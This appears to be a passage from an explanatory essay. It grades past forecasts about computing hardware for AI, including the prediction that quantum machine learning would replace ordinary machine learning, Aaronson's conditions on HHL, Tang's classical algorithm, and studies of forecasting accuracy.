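Newcomers' optical switches still lag behind Google's. PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer out of light, announced a switch in October 2026 that loses about a quarter of the light passing through it. The switch has eight ports (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). It takes up to 3 milliseconds to change a connection. Bergman and colleagues thought optical switches would need to do this in a nanosecond, about three million times faster, to handle individual packets.

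Copper still carries most of the data inside a rack, where distances are short and, as Bergman and colleagues wrote, the shortest links are almost free. It is nearing its limits there as speeds rise, according to Stokel-Walker's *Inside optical and the battle for scale* (2026). In October, three suppliers demonstrated working optical links within an AI rack at a trade show (Semiconductor Today, *Lumentum, Astera Labs and Corning demo 1060nm VCSEL-based PCIe-over-optics*), but production is still far from the volumes that would make such links as cheap as copper.

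## Quantum computing: the forecast that it would replace ordinary machine learning

PsiQuantum developed its optical switch while working toward a much harder product, a quantum computer. In the 2010s, Google's quantum researchers expected such machines to transform machine learning, and their leader reportedly predicted that quantum machine learning would replace the ordinary kind within ten years.

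### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squares of the amplitudes. A group of qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of bits, so 30 qubits have 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. A single operation can change all of these amplitudes at once.

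But a measurement returns only one string of 30 bits and destroys the rest. A theorem called Holevo's bound rules out reliably getting more than about *n* ordinary bits out of *n* qubits, as Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*. Because amplitudes can be negative, designers of quantum algorithms can work around this limit by choosing operations that make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this for a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

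### Two links to machine learning

In May 2013 Google opened a Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab with NASA and an association of universities. It was built around a computer from the Canadian company D-Wave Systems. Training a model means finding the settings that make its errors smallest. In *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* (Neven, 2013), Hartmut Neven, the Google engineer behind the lab, compared this to looking for the lowest point in a landscape of hills and valleys. An ordinary computer starts somewhere and moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. A quantum computer has some chance of tunnelling through a ridge to a deeper valley behind it.

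D-Wave's method, quantum annealing, uses each qubit to represent a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to include a particular detector in an image recognizer. With 100 candidate detectors there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, too many to try one at a time. The machine starts with the qubits in an equal mixture of all combinations and gradually switches on couplings that give bad combinations a high energy. If the change is slow enough, the qubits tend to settle into a low-energy combination. Neven hoped the lab would lead to better models for speech recognition, web search and protein folding.

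The other link was an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd devised in 2008, now known as HHL. Many learning methods amount to solving a set of linear equations, *Ax* = *b*, where *A* and *b* come from the data and *x* holds the unknown weights. HHL stores *b* in amplitudes, so a billion numbers fit into 30 qubits. It splits *b* into components along directions that *A* only stretches, estimates each stretch factor and divides by it. For example, if *A* stretches one direction by 2 and another by 5, and *b* is 4 along the first and 10 along the second, then *x* is 2 along both. Under the right conditions, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of equations.

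According to Quanta Magazine's *Job One for Quantum Computers* (2018), the HHL algorithm suits a huge variety of machine learning techniques and needs far fewer steps than factoring a large number. Kristan Temme of IBM told the magazine that HHL might give quantum computers an advantage before anyone had built one that fully corrects its own errors.

### The dated forecasts

In 2014 Google hired the physicist John Martinis to build its own quantum chips. In *Google's Quantum Dream Machine* (2015), he guessed that he could demonstrate a small but useful quantum computer in two or three years. The article named machine learning as the new industry's first application. In June 2016, when Google's chip had nine qubits, the physicist Daniel Lidar told the science writer Philip Ball (2016) that devices with more than 40 could arrive in a couple of years.

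Hartmut Neven of Google made a much bolder forecast. It is recorded in the headline of a blog post of 14 June 2016, in which he "predicts that within 10 years there will only be" quantum machine learning, and none on classical (ordinary) computers. The headline paraphrases him, so his own words may have been milder. He may also have made the forecast earlier, in which case the ten years ended before June 2026.

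Nine months later, Neven and his colleagues wrote in *Nature* that they expected investment in small quantum devices to bring returns even without full error correction (Mohseni, Read and colleagues, 2017, *Commercialize Quantum Technologies in Five Years*). They wrote that quantum-assisted optimization and inference "could empower" new AI systems, with uses from warehouse automation to self-driving cars. A press report, *The Race to Sell True Quantum Computers Begins Before They Really Exist* (2017), took the article to mean that Google would produce a viable quantum computer within five years.

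### Objections at the time

Martinis had doubts about D-Wave. Before joining Google, he helped test one of its machines and found it no better than conventional computers on the problems it was designed for, according to Physics Today's *Google unveils plans to build its own quantum computer* (2014). In December 2015, Google reported that a newer D-Wave machine had solved some problems up to 100 million times faster than one standard method running on a single processor core. The researchers had designed those problems to favour quantum tunnelling, and noted that other ordinary methods could solve most problems of that type in comparable time.

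Neven's landscape comparison also turned out to fit neural networks poorly. Training that moves downhill gets stuck only where the ground rises in every direction. A real landscape has two dimensions, but a network has millions of weights, and at most flat points some directions lead down. Developers also don't need the lowest point, since a model that fits its training examples perfectly may have memorized their errors. AlexNet's developers had trained it by moving downhill the year before the lab opened.

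Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computing, took on HHL and the learning algorithms that followed from it. In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (Aaronson, 2015) and the discussion below the post, he set out conditions that a problem has to meet before HHL brings an exponential gain:

1. The computer has to load *b* quickly. Reading a billion numbers one by one takes a billion steps, which uses up the gain before the algorithm starts.
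2. The matrix *A* has to be sparse, meaning that each equation involves only a few of the unknowns, and the computer needs a quick way to find which ones.
3. *A* has to be well-conditioned, so that a small change in *b* cannot cause a large change in *x*. The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.01*y* = 2.01 fail this test. Their solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 1, but if 2.01 becomes 2.02, the solution jumps to *x* = 0, *y* = 2.
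4. The user has to be content with a few properties of *x*. Each run yields at most 30 bits, so listing a billion unknowns would take tens of millions of runs even at one bit each.

An engineer commenting under the post added that ordinary methods already solve many of the equations engineers care about in a number of steps proportional to *N*, the number of equations. If loading the data also takes *N* steps, HHL offers no speedup. Aaronson agreed that the conditions were demanding but thought HHL would probably find practical uses in a world with quantum computers. The experiment he could cite at the time had solved a system of two equations.

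Supporters often met the loading condition by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would load stored data into amplitudes on demand. Nobody has built a practical one, and a researcher in *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025) still saw good arguments that QRAM is unrealistic. Huang and colleagues report that the best known error-corrected design needs resources that grow in proportion to the amount of data, which is the growth HHL was supposed to avoid.

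### How Tang matched a quantum algorithm

Product recommendation looked like the most commercial of the learning applications. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed a quantum algorithm that could suggest products from a huge table of customers and purchases in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the table's size. Ewin Tang, an undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, set out to prove that no ordinary computer could do this, but in 2018 found an algorithm for ordinary computers that could.

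The trick also works on a simpler task, which Huang and colleagues pose as a puzzle. Suppose two lists, *x* and *y*, describe the tastes of two customers, scaled so that the squares in each list add up to 1. A common way to measure their similarity is to multiply matching entries and add the results. A quantum computer that can load both lists into amplitudes can estimate this sum very quickly, even for lists with a billion entries.

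An ordinary computer can do it by drawing entries at random. It picks entry *i* with probability *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, writes down *y<sub>i</sub>*/*x<sub>i</sub>* and averages over many draws, because

$$\sum_i x_i^2 \times \frac{y_i}{x_i} = \sum_i x_i y_i$$

If *x* = (0.8, 0.6) and *y* = (0.6, 0.8), the computer picks the first entry 64 percent of the time and records 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and it picks the second entry 36 percent of the time and records 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33. The average is 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 1.33 ≈ 0.96, which matches the inner product, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8. The average of ten thousand draws is within about 0.01 of the exact value, however long the lists are.

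The ordinary computer needs a way to pick entries with those probabilities. A quantum computer that can load *x* into its amplitudes can do this by loading the list and measuring it, so a fair comparison should give the ordinary computer an equivalent to that fast loading step. A tree of running totals provides one, taking about 30 steps to pick from a billion entries. Tang applied the same reasoning to the whole table. Customers' tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns, so a modest random sample of rows and columns, weighted by their squares, is enough to find them.

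Tang's result and its successors apply to tables with a few dominant patterns. HHL still has an exponential advantage on some other problems, assuming quantum computers are more powerful than ordinary ones, as most experts believe. The quantum recommendation algorithm also remains faster, but by a smaller, polynomial factor. Huang and colleagues conclude that HHL offers only modest speedups for many of the practical applications once proposed for it.

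### The hardware and the scores

In October 2019 Google announced that a chip using 53 qubits had done a calculation beyond the reach of ordinary computers, a milestone that physicists call quantum supremacy. Martinis and Boixo (2019), in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, presented this milestone as a short-term goal that would show the designs were on the right track. The chip ran a random sequence of operations and sampled the output, a task with little practical use. It finished in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years. PBS's *Google says it just achieved "quantum supremacy." Is it true?* reported IBM's reply that its supercomputer could do the calculation in 2.5 days.

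Google introduced its next major chip, Willow, in December 2024, with 105 qubits. Aaronson noted in *The Google Willow thing* that the qubits held their state five times as long as in 2019 and that errors in two-qubit operations had fallen from about 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent or less. At an error rate of 0.3 percent, a calculation with 1,000 such operations finishes without an error about 5 percent of the time. Long calculations therefore need logical qubits, which spread their state over many physical qubits so that the machine can detect and repair errors. Google used 101 of Willow's qubits to store one logical qubit.

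Slashdot's *Google's Quantum Computer Makes a Big Technical Leap* reports that in October 2025 Google's Willow quantum chip ran an algorithm called Quantum Echoes 13,000 times faster than a top supercomputer could. It also reports that another quantum computer of similar quality can check the result. The algorithm may help chemists work out the structure of molecules, according to Albergotti's *Google's new research reveals real-life quantum use* (2025). It does not train or run AI models, though its results could one day serve as training data.

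| Forecast | Due | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinis, 2015: a small but useful quantum computer | 2017–2018 | No useful machine by then | wrong |
| Lidar, 2016: more than 40 qubits | about 2018 | IBM and Google had announced larger chips by early 2018 | right |
| Neven, 2016: only quantum machine learning | by June 2026 | Developers train and run AI on ordinary accelerators | wrong |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2017: commercial quantum technology | March 2022 | Companies sold machines and access, but no proven advantage in practical work | partly right |

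Neven's forecast would have been wrong even if he had said that quantum computers would do only a thousandth of machine learning by 2026. For the original forecast to come true, quantum hardware had to grow by many orders of magnitude while ordinary hardware stood still, but Nvidia's chips became about a thousand times faster on neural networks. Orzel (2025), in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, wrote that the quantum computing and AI that exist have basically nothing to do with each other.

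The *Nature* article did better because it made several claims. It expected quantum supremacy soon, and Google announced it within three years. Customers could also buy time on quantum computers well before 2022, but they mostly used it to experiment. The AI claim is too vague to grade because "could empower" fits any outcome, though no such system was in commercial use by the deadline. John Preskill (2018), a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, was more careful, and his judgment has held up well. He expected a substantial impact in the decades ahead but saw little reason for confidence about commercial value in the next five to ten years.

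In November 2022, eight months after the five-year forecast period ended, Neven told a Google colleague that he had about a hundred qubits and needed about a million for a large, useful machine, which he hoped to have by the end of the decade (The Quantum Insider, 2022). That would take more than 13 doublings in seven or eight years, or about one every seven months. The number of qubits on Google's chips doubled once between 2019 and 2024, although Google could also link many chips together.

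In February 2025 Neven made another five-year forecast, this time for applications that only quantum computers can run. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had forecast a wait of at least 20 years, as The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI Head Sees Commercial Quantum Within Five Years* (2025) reported. A month later Google's hardware director, Julian Kelly, also forecast about five years. By then the expected uses were mainly in physics, materials and medicine, and The Quantum Insider's *Google Executive Says Quantum Applications Could Arrive in Five Years* (2025) described AI uses as speculative. All these forecasts are *not yet due*.

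### The 2026 proof of a memory advantage

The best new evidence for quantum machine learning is a mathematical proof from April 2026. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), including Neven and Preskill, proved that a small quantum computer can do certain learning tasks for which an ordinary computer needs exponentially more memory. The tasks are sorting items into two classes, summarizing many measurements in one number, and solving linear equations.

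The method avoids QRAM by reading the data as a stream. The computer uses each example to make a small rotation in the quantum state, then discards the example. Suppose there are four items, each with a yes or no label, and the computer receives 400 random examples. Whenever it reads a "yes" item, it turns that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. Each item comes up about 100 times, so a "yes" item's amplitude turns by about 180 degrees, which flips its sign, while a "no" item's amplitude doesn't turn. Two qubits then hold an approximate copy of the table of labels. If a "yes" item comes up 110 times, its amplitude turns by 198 degrees instead of 180, but using more examples reduces such errors.

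To see why an ordinary computer struggles, imagine that each useful clue is scattered over *N* noisy examples. A machine with *S* bits of memory can carry at most *S* bits from one block of *N* examples to the next. After *M* examples it has collected at most about *S* × *M*/*N* bits, and this has to reach *Q*<sub>C</sub>, the number of clues an ordinary computer needs. A quantum computer that has to consult the data *Q* times needs about *NQ*<sup>2</sup> examples. Given the same number of examples, the ordinary machine therefore needs

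$$S \gtrsim \frac{Q_C}{Q^2}$$

For the hardest problem that Zhao and colleagues use, *Q* is a small constant and *Q*<sub>C</sub> is almost as large as *N*, so the ordinary machine has to store nearly the whole dataset. Unlike the argument for HHL, this one doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about what ordinary computers can do.

The proof meets some of Aaronson's conditions and leaves others in place:

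| Condition | In the 2026 method |
|---|---|
| Fast loading | Not met: loading takes about *N* steps, but almost no memory |
| Sparse data | Still required |
| Well-conditioned matrix | Still required |
| Partial answers are enough | Met: the output is a compact model that an ordinary computer can use for predictions |

Because loading the data takes so long, the advantage is in memory and not necessarily in time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may well finish sooner, since its circuits are faster. Their lower bounds also rely on datasets constructed to be hard, so they apply to ordinary methods that must work on all data, but not necessarily to a method tailored to film reviews.

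The tests used real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched ordinary methods that stored ten thousand to a million times as many numbers. Those methods therefore needed between 600,000 and 60 million numbers, or at most a few hundred megabytes, which a phone can hold. The quantum results are predictions from the theory, because simulating the full calculation on 60 qubits was impractical.

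The memory saving would matter more for a data stream too large to store. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, an account by one of the researchers, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, whose operators keep perhaps one in 100,000 particle collisions for lack of storage. But the collider produces petabytes of data an hour, and even one petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second. Error-corrected machines like Google's would manage perhaps a million steps a second, so a quantum computer would have to load much of the data in parallel to keep up. Zhao and colleagues think the method is well suited to parallel loading but have not yet worked out how to do it.

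According to the same account, the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models. The proof uses learning methods similar to those common before deep learning. The Quantum Insider's *Study Finds Exponential Quantum Advantage in Machine Learning Tasks* (2026) notes that practical impact depends on advances in hardware and error correction, and the commentator Hagar wrote that the required machine does not yet exist.

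### Neven's new date

Neven restated the larger hope in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay written with the physicist Maria Spiropulu. They describe AI and quantum computing as "largely distinct technologies" today, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 forecast. They now predict that the two will have merged by the time AI turns 100, or around 2050, since they count AI as about 75 years old.

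The prediction is not yet due, and it is much easier to fulfil than the forecast that quantum computing would replace ordinary machine learning. Quantum AI here means artificial intelligence with access to quantum computing. A language model that sends an occasional chemistry problem to a quantum computer would qualify, even if it was trained entirely on ordinary chips.

The most ambitious claim is that a quantum algorithm could train certain neural networks in far fewer steps than ordinary hardware needs. If a network has about as many weights as training examples, *n*, then *t* passes through the data take about *t* × *n*<sup>2</sup> steps on ordinary hardware and would take about *n* + *t* × log *n* with the quantum algorithm. For a trillion examples and a single pass, that is about 10<sup>12</sup> steps instead of 10<sup>24</sup>. The algorithm needs QRAM, though, and Spiropulu and Neven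 say it is still an open research question how to build error-corrected QRAM at a reasonable cost.

They also list quantum versions of common learning methods and give a caveat for each, such as the difficulty of getting data in and out, or the lack of a demonstrated advantage on real data. They point out that neural networks succeeded through trial and error, and that nobody can properly test the quantum versions until the machines are large enough for useful datasets.

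So far, most of the practical help has gone from machine learning to quantum computing. Google's AlphaQubit, a neural network based on the Transformer, uses a quantum chip's error checks to identify which errors have occurred. It beat the best human-designed methods, and Google trained it on errors simulated on ordinary computers.

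## Which errors in reasoning the forecasts share

The table lists the main forecasts in order of date, with their grades. A dash means that there was no claim to grade.

| Forecast | Hardware claim | Grade | AI claim | Grade | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2011 | Power limits hold processors to a 7.9-fold gain and leave over half of an 8 nm chip dark | partly right | none | – | 2024, later 2018 |
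| Taylor, 2012 | Specialized circuits fill the dark area | right | none | – | none |
| Grace, 2013 | none | – | Algorithms add 50–100 percent as much as hardware | partly right | none |
| Simon, 2013 | No exascale machine before 2020 | right | none | – | 2020 |
| Horowitz, 2014 | Further gains need specialized engines | right | none | – | none |
| IBM, 2014 | Ten billion neurons on one kilowatt | too vague to grade | Handheld devices that see and hear | partly right | none |
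| Optalysys, 2014 | Optical computer with 17.1 exaflop/s | wrong | none | – | 2020 |
| ITRS, 2015 | Gates stop shrinking at 10 nm, then transistors stack | partly right | none | – | 2021–2024 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Supercomputers do not match the brain before 2037 | not yet due on his test, wrong for AI data centres | No singularity this century | not yet due | 2037; 2100 |
| Bergman and colleagues, 2016 | Light moves data, electronics computes | right | none | – | none |
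| Neven, 2016 | Quantum computers big enough for all machine learning (implied) | wrong | Quantum replaces ordinary machine learning | wrong | June 2026 |
| Shen and colleagues, 2016 | Optical chips 100 times faster than electronics | too vague to grade | none | – | none |
| Aimone, 2017 | Two or three more generations of transistors | partly right | Brain-inspired algorithms improve exponentially | partly right | none |
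| Mohseni and colleagues, 2017 | Commercial quantum technology | partly right | It "could empower" AI | too vague to grade | March 2022 |
| Huang, 2017 | GPUs "1000X by 2025" | right for neural networks | none | – | 2025 |
| Brockman, 2018 | Tenfold yearly growth in AI computing lasts five more years | wrong | none | – | 2023 |
| Hennessy and Patterson, 2018 | Specialized chips supply most further gains | right | none | – | 2028 |
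| Carey, 2018 | The tenfold yearly growth ends within ten years | right | No general human-level AI for six years | right | 2028; 2024 |
| Garfinkel, 2019 | The tenfold yearly growth is unsustainable | right | AI progress slows "pretty soon" | wrong | none |

Eleven of the 19 forecasts made no claim about AI, so the idea that hardware forecasters misjudged AI often comes from what readers inferred. IBM gets partial credit because phones did gain the ability to recognize images and sounds, though on other companies' conventional chips. Every hardware claim that failed outright was too optimistic, except Dettmers's.

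### Parallelism, specialized chips and better algorithms

A common explanation is that the forecasters overlooked parallelism, specialized chips and better algorithms. Most of them did consider at least one of these:

| Forecaster | Parallelism | Specialized chips | Better algorithms | Would the missing factor repair the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | modelled | thought impractical for most software | left out | for AI only |
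| Dettmers | discounted because networks are slow | discounted for the same reason | rejected | yes |
| Carey | included | included | mentioned, without a rate | little to repair |
| IBM | included | included | left out | no |
| Optalysys | included | included | left out | no |
| ITRS | outside its subject | outside its subject | outside its subject | no |

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modeled GPU-like chips and highly parallel programs, but neither produced anything close to the thousandfold gain of AI chips. They did not estimate the gains from low-precision numbers, matrix units and sparsity, which multiply to a factor of 400 in Dally's breakdown. Including that estimate would have corrected readers' inferences about AI without changing the forecast for ordinary software.

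Dettmers knew that GPUs were fast, but wrote that slow networks between computers severely limited them. He thought deep learning would run slower on some highly ranked supercomputers than on a desktop. He also argued against expecting better algorithms. Evolution had optimized the brain for hundreds of millions of years while food was scarce, so he thought it naive to expect a simpler method to match it. He added that the claim that better algorithms would come was useless for prediction because nobody could disprove it.

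A forecaster can still put a number on an uncertain factor. Suppose Dettmers had kept his slowest hardware pace, a doubling every three years, and added Hernandez and Brown's later estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. His gap of 21 doublings would then close in

$$\frac{21}{1/3 + 1/1.33} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

or around 2034, instead of 2078. The rate may not carry over from image recognition, but including it moves the date by more than 40 years. One reader commented that hardware for neural networks was on a steep curve that would level out in 10 to 15 years. Dettmers made his own assumption explicit in another reply, where he said the predictions would hold if "we stick to this hardware".

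IBM, Optalysys and Google's quantum researchers promoted their hardware for its parallelism and specialization. They left out how fast GPUs, and the methods suited to them, would improve. Including this would have made their forecasts look worse. The common explanation, that forecasters overlooked parallelism and specialization, therefore accounts for only some of the forecasts that were too pessimistic.

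Carey allowed for all three factors, and his argument held for the trend he was given, but that trend was weakly supported. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, OpenAI had measured the 3.4-month doubling from only about 15 systems.

### Treating one part's limit as the limit of the whole

Journalists who read the chip roadmap concluded that chips would stop improving when gates stopped shrinking, and Dettmers thought slow improvement in network links would limit training. Engineers worked around both limits.

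The mistake is older than these forecasts. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, describes a 1997 book in which the physicist Michio Kaku predicted that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020. Kaku expected chip printing with ultraviolet light to reach its limits, then X-rays or electron beams to replace it and reach theirs, forcing chip makers to switch to optical, molecular or DNA computers. He was unusual among the futurists in expecting trouble for Moore's law, but he misjudged when it would come and was too sure that these new kinds of computers would take over.

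Looking only at the overall trend can also mislead. The futurist Ray Kurzweil fitted curves to the history of computing and predicted that its growth rate would rise. At the time, according to Luu, undergraduate courses already taught that Dennard scaling was about to end. Luu thinks a sensible forecast in 2000 for the computers of 2022 would have put a lot of weight on much slower gains and some on various ways of keeping up the pace. Gains did slow for ordinary processors, while AI accelerators kept up the pace.

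### Tests unlike AI work

Forecasters tended to choose tests that favoured their conclusions. Those who doubted conventional chips judged them on work that used little of their arithmetic speed, such as HPCG or ordinary desktop programs, while those who backed new machines chose work that suited them, such as tiny photographs for TrueNorth or problems built around quantum tunnelling for D-Wave.

This may not have been deliberate. Dettmers believed HPCG overstated deep learning performance, and Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were writing in 2011, before AlexNet existed. But by 2015, forecasters could have timed the training of a published network, which would have been a much better guide to AI than a general-purpose test.

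### Budgets that stay fixed

Over half of the doublings in training compute between AlexNet and Grok 4 came from using more chips, which required more spending. Some of the errors that people attribute to overlooking parallelism were therefore errors about how much developers would spend.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues held power fixed at 125 watts, and Dettmers doubted that anyone could justify a power plant for one computer. Carey did consider that AI might earn enough to pay for its own growth, but only as an extreme case in which the economy grew tenfold a year.

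For a while the evidence seemed to support them. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the computing used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to OpenAI's trend would have taken about 100 times the computing of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. In *AI and Compute*, a policy brief that shares its title with OpenAI's article, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote that such growth clearly could not last long. They were right about OpenAI's rate, but 14 months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which had been trained with nearly 70 times the computing of GPT-3.

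Measuring past spending would not have helped much either. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the cost of large training runs grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2015 and 2022. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found growth of 2.8-fold a year for the largest models. The difference may partly reflect which models each study included.

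### Laboratory machines against a moving rival

A new machine has to beat the GPUs on sale when it reaches customers, not those on sale when its designers announce it. Nvidia's speed on neural networks roughly doubled every year from 2012 to 2022. If a prototype is *A* times as fast as current GPUs and takes *t* years to become a product, its lead at launch is

$$\frac{A}{2^t}$$

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, writes that a next-generation chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, while hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. A tenfold lead shrinks to 1.25-fold in three years, and even a thousandfold lead is gone after ten. Earlier specialized machines had lost their leads in the same way, but to ordinary processors.

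### Forecasting one's own product

IBM, Optalysys and Google's quantum group all made forecasts about machines they were building, and their largest claims did badly. Optalysys correctly forecast a prototype five months ahead, but its forecast of an exascale machine six years ahead was wrong. The company was looking for customers and investors, which gave it a reason to set the long-term performance figure high.

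Jensen Huang, like Optalysys, was selling something, but his forecast did well. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) carries a notice that the roadmap was written "without regard to any commercial considerations" about particular products, yet the roadmap's forecast of transistor spacing was wrong by a factor of two. Huang extended a rate of improvement that products on sale had already kept up for years. Optalysys had no product on sale, so it had no such record to extend.

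### What the accurate forecasters did

Taylor, Horowitz, and Hennessy and Patterson began with the same power limit as Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues. They considered how designers would respond to it and arrived at specialized circuits. As chip designers, they also had an interest in that answer, since it meant more work for their profession.

Bergman and colleagues worked on optical links and predicted a role for them, but they also calculated how cheap the links would have to become and asked which customers could bring prices down.

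Some forecasters did well by being cautious. Simon took the safe side of a bet against a bold claim, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets in much the same way when Luu examined his record. Luu notes that this method cannot predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Taylor and Horowitz gave no date, which also made it easier to be right. None of these accurate forecasters predicted how fast AI would grow.

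The people who forecast most accurately may never have published their forecasts. Luu recalls that in 2012 quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to make very large bets on deep learning, including perhaps a billion dollars for hardware. A recollection is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but this one suggests that the most useful information was inside companies that could see their own demand. Google acted on similar information when it built the TPU.

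### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay offers a different explanation for why some technologies lost. A research idea wins the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits existing machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers first described backpropagation in the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. But ordinary processors fetched data from memory through a single channel and were bad at large matrix multiplications. Essays from the early 1980s argued that neural networks needed massive parallelism. Companies did build parallel machines, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but most were designed for logic programming, then a leading approach to AI. These machines also had no consumer market to fund improvements.

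GPUs had a market in video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

If luck matters this much, brain-like, optical and quantum machines may have lost for reasons other than merit. Hooker lists all three among the directions that struggle to get funding because they have no immediate commercial use. She also admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

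The argument from luck fits brain-like chips best, because researchers had to train pulse-based networks on GPUs, which suited the competing networks better. Even so, IBM got better results when it dropped the pulses. Luck explains less about optical computing, because converting signals uses energy whatever software exists. It explains even less about quantum machine learning, where slow data loading and Tang's algorithm would have been obstacles on any hardware.

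Specialized chips make the hardware lottery harder to escape. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same risk in generative AI, where designers optimize chips for the Transformer and may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware, because writing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available helps create a market for those machines.

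Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to support compressed networks, and low-precision arithmetic has since become standard. But like Carey and Thompson, she underestimated how much companies would pay for larger networks. She compared pursuing human-like intelligence through ever larger networks to building "a ladder to the moon", and cited GPT-3's training cost of over $12 million as a warning.

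### Wider studies of forecasting accuracy

Other researchers have graded much larger sets of forecasts, with very different results. The most favourable study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 that five sources, one of them a novel, made in the 1990s. Ten US Army scientists graded the forecasts. Kott and Perconti compare their result with two earlier studies, by Albright (2002) and Fye and colleagues (2013).

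| Study | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology: information | 87% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology: physical | 65% |
| Albright | Computers and communication, made in 1967 for 2000 | about 80% |
| Albright | Other fields, made in 1967 for 2000 | under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology more than ten years ahead | 14% |
| Luu | Kurzweil | 7% |
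| Luu | Kaku | 3% |
| Luu | Steve Yegge, a programmer writing about software | 50% |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. By that rule, brain-like chips, optical processors and quantum computers would all count as successes. Fye and colleagues required the date to be off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon. The roadmap's 2015 forecast of gate-all-around transistors for 2019 would have failed that test, because production began three years late, in 2022.

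An admirer counted 86 percent of a list of Kurzweil's predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu graded the same list, accepting only predictions that were true as written, and counted 7 percent as correct.

Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities and costs followed steady trends. Luu found that futurists who extended such trends did badly, often because a small error in the growth rate becomes a large one after many years. The two findings are compatible, since it is much easier to predict correctly that computers will get cheaper than to predict the date of a particular advance.

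Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count new technologies that nobody had forecast, though they consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious as forecasting one wrongly. Similarly, none of the 19 forecasts here predicted a billionfold growth in training compute.

Epoch AI reviewed more recent forecasts, in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most technical tests. They expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores.

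The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the high end of the growth that many assumed, gives only $19 billion.
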